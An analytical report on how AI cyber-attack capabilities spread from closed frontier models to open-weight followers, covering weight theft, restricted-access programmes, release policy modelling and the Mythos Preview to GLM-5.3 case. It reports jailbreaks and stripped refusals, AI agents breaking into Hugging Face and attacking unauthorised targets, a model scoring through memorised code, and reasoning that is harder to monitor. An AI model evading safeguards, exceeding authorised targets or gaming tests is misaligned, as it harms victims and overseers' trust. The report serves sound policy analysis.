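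Reasoning models followed the same pattern. OpenAI showed the first one, o1, in September 2024, and several developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Cloutier and colleagues see a recurring cycle in which a leading developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap.

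Companies that start late can still catch up. Some of the Chinese companies with leading open-weight models began working on them only after DeepSeek's success. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says many of them needed only six months to come close to the best open-weight models. They could learn from DeepSeek's published weights and methods, so their progress is weaker evidence of how fast a company could catch up with closed models.

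Closed developers now publish much less. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in detail in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that efficiency improvements were by then spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

Someone who changes jobs can take knowledge of which ideas worked, which failed and how to run a large training project. This can save the new employer many experiments, but the employee does not bring the old employer's chips and cannot legally bring its code or weights. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but nobody seems to have measured how much time such moves save.

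Staff also move to the richest companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the American companies pay about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living, and suspects that this is part of why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Published methods help the leading companies too, since they read DeepSeek's papers. If both sides gain equally from a technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

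Copying therefore explains why a particular advance does not stay exclusive for long, but it probably contributes less than distillation to closing the general gap. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need time to train a model with it, which Epoch AI assumes would take three months. If so, about half of a six-month lag would remain even if frontier developers had no secrets.

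### Stolen weights

Theft is the only one of these routes that transfers the whole model. A thief with the weights gets all of the model's capabilities and can remove its safeguards, so the wait in the catch-up formula falls to zero whatever the thief's budget. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and does not necessarily learn how to train the next one.

A thief could also get a model before its release. Developers test models internally for months, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a state that wants to lead rather than follow closely would have to steal these internal models. This is the worst case for a defender because the capability could reach an attacker before anyone outside the developer knows it exists.

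No confirmed theft of frontier model weights had become public by December 2025, so there is no data for measuring theft as a route. The known incidents are less serious. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's models, though a company can revoke such access.

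Developers' security may also be too weak to stop a determined attacker. RAND defines five security levels for AI developers, each based on a different kind of attacker. Google stated in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 had "been aligned with RAND SL2", the second level, which is meant to stop a lone professional but not a criminal syndicate or a state. That statement covers only one company, and others may be better or worse protected.

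A theft would not necessarily spread a capability widely. Criminals might sell or publish copies of a stolen model, but a state would have good reason to keep it secret, to hide the theft and to deny the model to its enemies. The assumption that only the developer's vetted partners have a capability could therefore fail against one state long before it failed against ordinary attackers, and the defender might not find out.

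### What still slows followers

With each of these routes except theft, a follower must still train its own model, which requires chips. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are based, and China's own chip production is behind. Meanwhile, American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. Tang Jie, whom Epoch names as Zhipu AI's chief executive, suggested that the gap might be widening.

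Chinese developers can get around the controls to some extent by smuggling chips or renting computing through the cloud. How much they obtain this way is uncertain, and so is the effect of the controls. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The controls have evidently not stopped Chinese developers from following, but without them Chinese developers might have followed more closely or taken the lead.

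Reinforcement learning is another large use of computing. In this stage, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training adjusts its weights according to how well it did. The model usually needs to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are only a partial substitute. The developer also has to build many practice environments with results that software can check. This training matters for cyber skills, which depend on reacting to the result of the previous step. A follower could copy a frontier model's style of reasoning fairly quickly and still be months behind on long attacks. This is consistent with AISI's finding that the lag was larger on cyber ranges than on short tasks.

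Serving users also takes computing power, so a company with few chips has to divide them between its customers and its research. If it cannot serve many customers, it earns less to spend on the next model. The shortage slows the developer but does little to slow the spread of a finished open-weight model, because people who download the weights supply their own hardware.

The leaders may also pull ahead by using their own models for research. They can run more copies of better models than a follower can, so if AI starts to do much of the research, their lead in capability could grow even if their lead in compute does not. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered the gains from using AI this way noticeable at most, but expected them to become important within a few years.

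Finally, a follower that catches up does not have to publish its weights. Alibaba has released most of its models openly but kept its best ones closed. Baidu, another Chinese company, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1. A model from either company could catch up with the American frontier, but it would shorten the open-weight lag only if the company published its weights.

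## What developers can control under closed, restricted and open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. Under closed or restricted access, the developer keeps those means, although users sometimes get around them.

| | Closed | Restricted access | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work unless a user gets round them | Developer relaxes them for vetted users | Users can remove them |
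| Filters and monitoring | Developer runs them | Developer runs them, but blocks less | Work only if the person running the model installs them |
| Banning a user | Possible | Possible, and the developer knows who the user is | Impossible |
| Fixing a weakness | Developer changes the service for everyone | Developer changes the service for everyone | Reaches only users who choose the new version |
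| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Possible | Impossible once others have copies |

### Closed release

A closed developer can combine trained refusals, filters, monitoring and bans, and these can be strict enough to hinder safety research. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web.

Safeguards can also fail. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one works for many different requests. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can block it for every user at once. However, an attacker who finds one has no reason to report it, and any exploit built with the model's help before the fix still works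 afterwards.

The developer can also withdraw a closed model completely. This is useful in an emergency but a drawback for customers who depend on the model. According to AISI, one benefit of open-weight models is that no provider can change or discontinue them.

A single model can be closed for some purposes and restricted for others. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September 2026 but limited its most powerful cyber abilities to selected users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions, which makes it harder to check why the model took a particular action.

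### Restricted access: Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals. In August, OpenAI divided it into two tiers, explaining that trusted defenders should have frontier models before attackers use such models at scale (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, offers general-purpose models without the usual cyber filters, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks. These models keep their trained refusals, so GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, still refuses some requests that would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). The upper tier, Daybreak Red, offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work and that refuse less often.

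OpenAI compared the models on a set of requests for advanced help with attacks, including getting past logins and gaining higher privileges on a system.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the filters raised Sol's rate by only half a percentage point, so its trained refusals alone blocked 98% of these requests. Those refusals would be the easiest safeguard to lose if OpenAI published the weights. The figures come from OpenAI's own test, and a determined attacker would probably succeed with more than 2% of requests.

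Applicants to Daybreak must prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept limits on use and make legal declarations, according to Shivam in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. Daybreak Red requires separate approval. Its customers send requests to a general name instead of a particular model, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI can therefore replace the model without customers having to do anything. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals are in Daybreak.

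GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for vulnerability research, joined the programme on 5 November 2026. OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, the highest level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Only selected Red customers can use it at first, and OpenAI plans to admit the rest of the tier within weeks. OpenAI also opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers on 5 November. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), requests that other software sends to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from approved networks. A thief with a customer's password would therefore usually need access to the customer's network too.

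Even these customers do not get unrestricted help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) lists protection against stolen credentials, checks that block high-risk assistance, and monitoring for new threats and for actions outside the user's authorisation. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

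OpenAI responded to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in the summer by training GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents this as one of the model's main features. In OpenAI's test, the model works on a difficult assignment surrounded by other services that are deliberately easy to break into, and an attack on any of these counts as a violation. GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51% of runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber, which committed none when given added safety instructions.

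That is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the same incident, so the model may perform worse in unfamiliar situations. The test also assumes an honest user. Keeping to assigned targets doesn't help if a customer lies about having permission to attack them, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting and monitoring to prevent that kind of misuse.

Restricting access to GPT-6 Cyber may keep less capability out of other users' hands than its Critical rating suggests, because Astra has the same rating and many more users. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. The security company Irregular found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. Much of a Red customer's advantage is therefore that the model refuses less, and someone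 who bypassed Astra's safeguards would have most of the same ability.

In early defensive work, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, and that the total was over five times what a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol achieved. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

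Reports disagree on how many of these flaws now have patches. The Vanguard USA also relays a statement that maintainers had patched all of them. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had only begun releasing fixes, and that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings. The second account is more plausible because the search was so large and so recent.

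Other developers have similar programmes. Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, and in October Anthropic reorganised its vetting around three levels of access.

### Why open release is irreversible

A developer that keeps a model closed can publish it later, but nobody can recall published copies. An open-weight developer therefore has to judge the model's risks before seeing what users will do with it. Better tools and further training may make the model more dangerous a year after release, when the developer can no longer limit access.

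Filters, monitoring and bans are separate from the model and act on requests that reach the developer's computers, so they don't work when someone runs the weights elsewhere.

Trained refusals come with the model, but they are stored in its weights along with everything else it has learned. Anyone who can change the weights can weaken the refusals while keeping most of the model's abilities. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for people with access to the weights.

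Some open-weight models refuse so few requests that attackers might not need the skill to remove safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but AISI could still test it.

Developers can supply safeguards for others to install. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. It could help a business that wants to run a chatbot responsibly, but an attacker would not install it.

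A developer can at least delay publication. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and released the weights of its largest version 264 days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after offering the model as a service. That gave outsiders very little time to test the model while Moonshot could still change its plans.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

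A developer can also estimate the risk before release by doing what a capable attacker might do afterwards. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, and reported the results in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The company trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. For biology, it used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cyber security, it used capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles in breaking into systems. It then compared the altered versions with other models.

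The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High level of the Preparedness Framework in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The approach is much more informative than testing the model as published, since the safeguards in the published version may not last. However, it gives only a lower limit on the worst case, because OpenAI's researchers were limited to the methods of 2025 and attackers can apply later ones to the same weights.

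The conclusion about gpt-oss may well still hold, but it is weak evidence about newer open-weight models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in both cyber and biology, including the cheapest. In 2025, an open-weight model that fell short of OpenAI's closed models was probably below High too. A developer that repeated the study now could find that its model is above the High threshold even though it is clearly worse than the best closed models.

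The comparison with other open-weight models also becomes easier to pass as those models improve. If each release adds only a little to what people can already download, every developer can reasonably call its own contribution marginal, even though ten such releases together may add a great deal. A fixed threshold such as High avoids this problem, as long as the developer does not change it.

### The withholding model

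Even a model that adds a dangerous capability might be worth releasing if attackers would soon have an equivalent anyway and defenders would not. Commey examines this possibility with a mathematical model of a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI model, meaning one useful for both attack and defence. Three groups are affected by the laboratory's decision:

- sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, who can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model;
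- opportunistic adversaries, who have little prospect of a substitute and become more numerous when access is easy;
- defenders spread across many organisations, who may or may not be able to get a substitute.

The laboratory can keep access controlled, publish after giving selected defenders a head start, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with minimal restrictions.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries obtain substitutes at a rate *λ*_S and defenders at a rate *λ*_D, so their average waits are 1/*λ*_S and 1/*λ*_D years. Each rate adds up every route to a substitute, including theft, distillation and other developers' releases. Commey then calculates how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years through a discount rate *ρ*:

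*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

Because *A* rises with *λ*, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders exactly when *λ*_S > *λ*_D, which is the model's central condition.

Commey's illustrative starting values for *λ* are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The probability that a group still lacks a substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Immediate release would raise the group's probability of having the capability at that point by the same amount. At one year, the increase is 39 percentage points for sophisticated adversaries, 50 for defenders, and 100 for opportunistic attackers with no other route. Release would therefore help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it would help opportunistic attackers most.

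The condition is harder to meet when the substitute is another open-weight model, because attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. That adds equally to both rates, so any difference between them has to come from other routes. Attackers can steal weights or use fraudulent accounts, while defenders can apply for vetted access. A programme like Daybreak raises *λ*_D only for the defenders it admits.

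A head start for selected defenders works only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate *μ* and the head start lasts *τ* years, the probability of success is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*_S) · (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*_S)*τ*)).

If adversaries wait six months on average, about the current lag of open-weight models, and the head start also lasts six months, defenders who need an average of three months to deploy would succeed 63% of the time. Those who need an average of a year would succeed only 26% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would raise that to only 33%. These percentages are illustrations, since Commey warns against treating the lag as an adversary's actual waiting time, but they show how much the benefit of a head start depends on how fast defenders patch.

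To find which policy is best overall, Commey also assigns values to the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. Commey compares the four policies across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, then repeats the comparison with narrower and wider input ranges. Each policy is best for some combinations in all three sets of ranges. In the middle set, publishing with safeguards is best for 43.6% of combinations, a head start for 31.3%, controlled access for 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions for 6.8%.

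These percentages depend on ranges that Commey chose rather than estimated from data, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the combinations in the narrowest range but 32.3% in the widest. The percentages are more useful for showing how the result changes with each input. As opportunistic misuse goes from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, controlled access's share of the wins rises from 2.5% to 38.2%. As adversaries go from the slowest quarter to the fastest at finding substitutes, that share falls only from 25.3% to 12.9%. A laboratory deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore find out how many unskilled attackers the model would enable, as well as what states can already do.

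The model's result favours safeguards because it assumes that refusals still deter some opportunistic adversaries, even though sophisticated ones remove the safeguards. That deterrence is plausible when a casual user would have to remove the safeguards personally. It is much less plausible once somebody publishes an altered copy, because others can then avoid the safeguards without any skill.

Another simplification is to treat a substitute as either adequate or inadequate. Kimi K3 had roughly caught up with a closed model from February on one network attack but could not match the leading models' most serious browser exploits, so whether it was an adequate substitute depended on the attack.

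### The dispute over open release

The argument for withholding is that it gives defenders time and lets the developer see what users do. Monitoring helps even when it does not stop an attack. OpenAI has reported a growing number of attempts to misuse or distil its models, which it knows about because the requests reach its own computers.

Supporters of open release answer that the safeguards on closed models also block defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's response team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. The team first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but they refused requests that contained real attack commands and exploit code. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

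Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue fixes the problem Hugging Face had. That may be true for organisations approved before an attack, but an unapproved victim would still have to apply during it. Some security researchers also complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. Sol's 2% completion rate under Blue makes the complaint understandable, although that test used attack-related requests, not the ordinary defensive work OpenAI designed the tier for.

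Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, but the model did not have to be available for everyone to download. Commey suggests that organisations such as power companies keep a vetted model on their own machines, which its developer need not publish, or that closed developers offer an emergency mode for identified responders. The first option would protect confidential evidence better, but each extra copy of the weights could be stolen. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model in reserve.

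The two sides also disagree about how far defenders can use what they get. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The calculation for defenders who need a year suggests that Papadatos is right about organisations that patch slowly. Delangue's argument is stronger for a company like Hugging Face, whose staff can start using a new model within days.

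Open weights have benefits beyond cyber defence. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team. Open-weight models also give customers an alternative to a few closed developers. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 405B cost developers about half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Commercial interests complicate the arguments for both closed and open release. A closed developer earns money from restricting access whether or not this improves security, and an open-weight developer can gain users even if other people are harmed by misuse.

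The case for withholding a model is strongest when it is the first to reach a dangerous capability, provided that defenders can use the time this gains. It weakens when an equivalent open-weight model appears, because attackers can then download most of the same capability. OpenAI can restrict access to GPT-6 Cyber, but it has no control over when another company publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities.

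## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: the spread of one capability in 2026

Anthropic had already run into this limit with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build working exploits without human help. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Within five months Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 and scheduled the release of its weights, and in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built exploits almost as often. Because the events are fairly easy to date and Anthropic ran the same tests on both models, the case gives a direct measure of how long restricted access kept one ability out of general use.

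### What Mythos Preview could do in April

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Browsers and operating systems have layers of protection, and an attacker who knows of a flaw may still need a lot of expert work to get past them. Until April, AI models were far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an experiment on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

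*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports results on two benchmarks that appeared over the following weeks and were hard enough to measure this ability. Given two hours for each of the 898 known vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 and Opus 4.6 in 15. The testers had switched some protections off, so the same flaws would be harder to exploit on a real machine. ExploitBench, the test of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, uses software to check each attempt for 16 separate abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview managed to run such code using 21 of the flaws, and no other model with the same agent software managed it with any.

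Anthropic produced those figures by running its own models, but the ExploitBench team verified the results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports the British government's tests, also calls the model a step up on earlier ones. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, as Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, and a year earlier no model could solve any.

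Some people in the industry thought the alarm was excessive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and reported the security firm Aisle's claim that its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that only Mythos could find such flaws, but it does not explain the jump from two exploits to 181.

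### The 143 days between the two releases

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives its partners Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 19 May | IBM says it has joined | 42 |
| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more organisations | 56 |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights | 111 |
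| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 as a service | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai's planned date for GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |

Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to run safety checks. KrASIA reports that Z.ai also limited the model's most sensitive cyber functions at first to selected partners and verified users. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights came out 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Mythos Preview. CAISI was describing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by 17 September, so the interval was at most 163 days.

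On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that Mythos-level models would become widely available in the next 6 to 12 months, which meant late November at the earliest. It took a little over three months, so even the low end of their range was nearly twice the actual time.

One reason for the speed is that Z.ai built on an existing model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company only trained GLM-5.2 further, without changing its design, and GLM-5.3 followed 59 days after its predecessor. Z.ai had the model practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. In the company's own tests, the model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anthropic says it never trained Mythos Preview specifically for these skills, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. A follower can train directly for such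 an ability, and may reach it with a less capable model.

This also means that anyone could download weights in June that already contained most of what GLM-5.3 needed. In principle, another group could have done the extra training itself, but it would have been a large project. Z.ai needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it used AI agents to make them.

Z.ai's two-week delay was much shorter than Anthropic's restriction, which had no end date. Two weeks is enough to test a model and warn a few partners, but hardly enough to repair much software. According to research that Mosk cites, a flaw that attackers are already using stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and an average of 34 after someone detects the attack.

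### How close GLM-5.3 came

Anthropic published its comparison on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
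| ExploitBench, overall score | 54.4% (tested by Z.ai) | 57.2% (tested by CAISI) |
| Anthropic's binary-exploitation test | 4% | 6% |

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports 410 attempts for each model, which is ten for each of the 41 flaws. The success rates differ by 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.6 points either way, so the test does not show that either model succeeds more often. Repeated attempts at one flaw are not independent, so the true margin is wider. A model that always exploited five of the flaws and never the other 36 would also score 50 out of 410, so the totals do not show whether GLM-5.3 can exploit as many different flaws as Mythos Preview.

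The binary-exploitation test requires full control over what a program does next. GLM-5.3 achieved this on 4% of 100 randomly selected tasks. With so few successes, the gap between 4% and 6% is not meaningful, and both models failed nearly every time. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none of the tasks, and neither did Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Four successes against none could be luck for any single pair of models, but luck is a less likely explanation when four other models all solved none. The test is also internal to Anthropic, so Z.ai could not have tuned GLM-5.3 for it.

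In both tests, someone else chooses the model's target. Anthropic also had security researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. Because experts were working with the model, these results do not show what a beginner would have achieved.

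GLM-5.3 had caught up with the frontier of April, but the frontier had since advanced. By Z.ai's own figures, Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. April's level of capability would still be enough for many attackers.

GLM-5.3 and Claude differed much more in their safeguards than in their abilities. Anthropic's testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

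Almost everyone who published a comparison of the two models had some reason to report a small gap. Anthropic sells closed models, is considering a stock-market listing and has called for regulation, and a report that a free rival is dangerous helps with all three. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had issued a similar warning three days after GLM-5.3's launch. A small gap also suits Z.ai, which wants customers to think its model is nearly as good as Anthropic's.

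CAISI's assessment of 17 September found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI estimated the model was about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, within days of Mythos Preview's release. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it has no model to sell, so the match between its estimate and the release dates makes it hard to dismiss Anthropic's exploit counts as marketing.

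### Attacks with many steps

An exploit usually gets an attacker only part of the way into an organisation. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. No open-weight model had done as well in Irregular's tests, but the leading closed models were far ahead. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The scenarios differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

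Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Counting from that release, GLM-5.3 lagged closed models by about eight months, much longer than it did in building exploits. AISI had found the same pattern with GLM-5.2.

Irregular also warned about how to read such results. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had seen much of the original code in training. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was always there. In some runs, the memory only supported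 a conclusion that the model had already reached, so the 80% figure overstates how many successes depended on it.

Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem does not necessarily favour GLM-5.3 over Mythos Preview. It does mean scores on well-known code may overstate what either model could do to a company's private software. The session in which GLM-5.3 helped find unreported browser flaws is better evidence on this point than any benchmark.

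By November another Chinese developer's model was close to a restricted American one. Vals, an AI evaluation company, built two simulated company networks and counted how many objectives each model reached. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%. On the harder network, where a model had to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21. If both networks counted equally towards the totals, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead on the easier one, by about 78% to 75%.

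Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's open model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's restricted model. An attacker could make at least five attempts with the open model for the price of one with the restricted model.

Two networks are a small sample, and the test did not include OpenAI's more specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Irregular and Vals both work in AI testing, and dramatic results bring them publicity, but that does not explain why Irregular found a wide gap and Vals a narrow one. Their results probably differ because Vals counted partial progress and Irregular counted only completed attacks, so a model that gets through two-thirds of an attack earns two-thirds of the credit from Vals and none from Irregular.

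### Why the interval is shorter than Epoch's lag

Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That is about two months more than the 4.7 months between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but both figures can be right.

The index combines several cyber benchmarks, while the interval concerns one ability. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, and KrASIA described its progress as confined to a narrow set of capabilities. Such a model can match Mythos Preview at building exploits but score lower on the index because it does worse on other benchmarks.

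Mythos Preview's improvement was uneven. Epoch AI says its index shows a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which people missed at first because models were already near the maximum score on many older benchmarks. When the frontier jumps, a small difference in score can change the estimated lag by months. If GLM-5.3 fell slightly short of Mythos Preview on the index, its lag would be 6.7 months measured from the last closed model it did match, perhaps Opus 4.6 from 5 February, but 4.7 months measured from Mythos Preview.

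The end date matters as well. Epoch published its figure in October, by which time Mythos Preview was six months old.

For a defender who relies on attackers being unable to build browser exploits, the relevant interval is 4.7 months. A defence that fails only against a long intrusion through a network probably had more time.

### What Glasswing's partners found

A commentary in Lawfare compared restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gains time that only helps if somebody uses it to make vaccines. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits for the effort and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also had access from the start.

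Within about a month, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. This is the project's most quoted result, but it doesn't measure how many were fixed. Most of the flaws were still undisclosed at that point. As of 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own team had found with the model.

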